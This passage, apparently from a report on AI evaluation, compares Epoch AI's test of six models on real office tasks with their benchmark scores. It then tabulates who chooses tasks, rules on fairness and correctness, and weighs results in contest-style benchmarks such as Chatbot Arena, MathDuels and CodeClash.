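In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI compared benchmark results with performance on its own office work by giving six models 11 tasks, including graphic design and short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but both averaged 65% on the work tasks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

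*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six newer models on real Epoch tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of the index.

The October test covered one organisation and only 11 tasks. A single task could shift a model's average by up to about nine points, so the tie at 65% could hide a real difference. The index is built from benchmarks in general, so neither study tests contests directly. But the reasons Hong, Burnham and Bye give for the gap between benchmarks and work also apply to contests. Benchmarks often compare models with earlier models instead of with people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. A duel has both limitations, and using a program to check answers restricts the choice of tasks further.

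### Who makes the judge's decisions?

The table below applies the four decisions from the cube problem to real designs. A program can rule on answers without human help, but people still choose how to weigh the results, even when they use a formula to do the arithmetic.

| Design | Choosing the task | Ruling it fair | Ruling the answer right | Weighing the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Experts who submit questions | Organisers | Answer key | Organisers |
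| Epoch AI's work tasks | Epoch staff | Epoch staff | Human graders | Average over tasks |
| Chatbot Arena | Users | No separate check | Users, by voting | Rating formula |
| Auto-Arena | One model, then the two contestants | No separate check | Five models, by voting | Rating formula |
| The Metanym Game | Organiser | Organiser | Council of five contestants | Organiser's formula |
| Critique-Resilient Benchmarking | Proposer, within 44 topics | Rival models, with people for split decisions | Proposer, if it accepts the answer; otherwise judge models or people | Separate ratings for the two roles |
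| MathDuels | Proposer, within six areas | Verifier model, if any answer differs | Program, or the verifier model if any answer differs | Equal weight for the two roles |
| The Token Games | Proposer | Program, by testing the proposer's solution | Program | One point per failure, then ratings |
| CodeClash | Organisers, by choosing the arenas | Organisers | Program that runs the arena | Rounds won, then ratings |
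| Game Arena chess | Organisers, by choosing the game | Rules of chess | Program | Rating formula |
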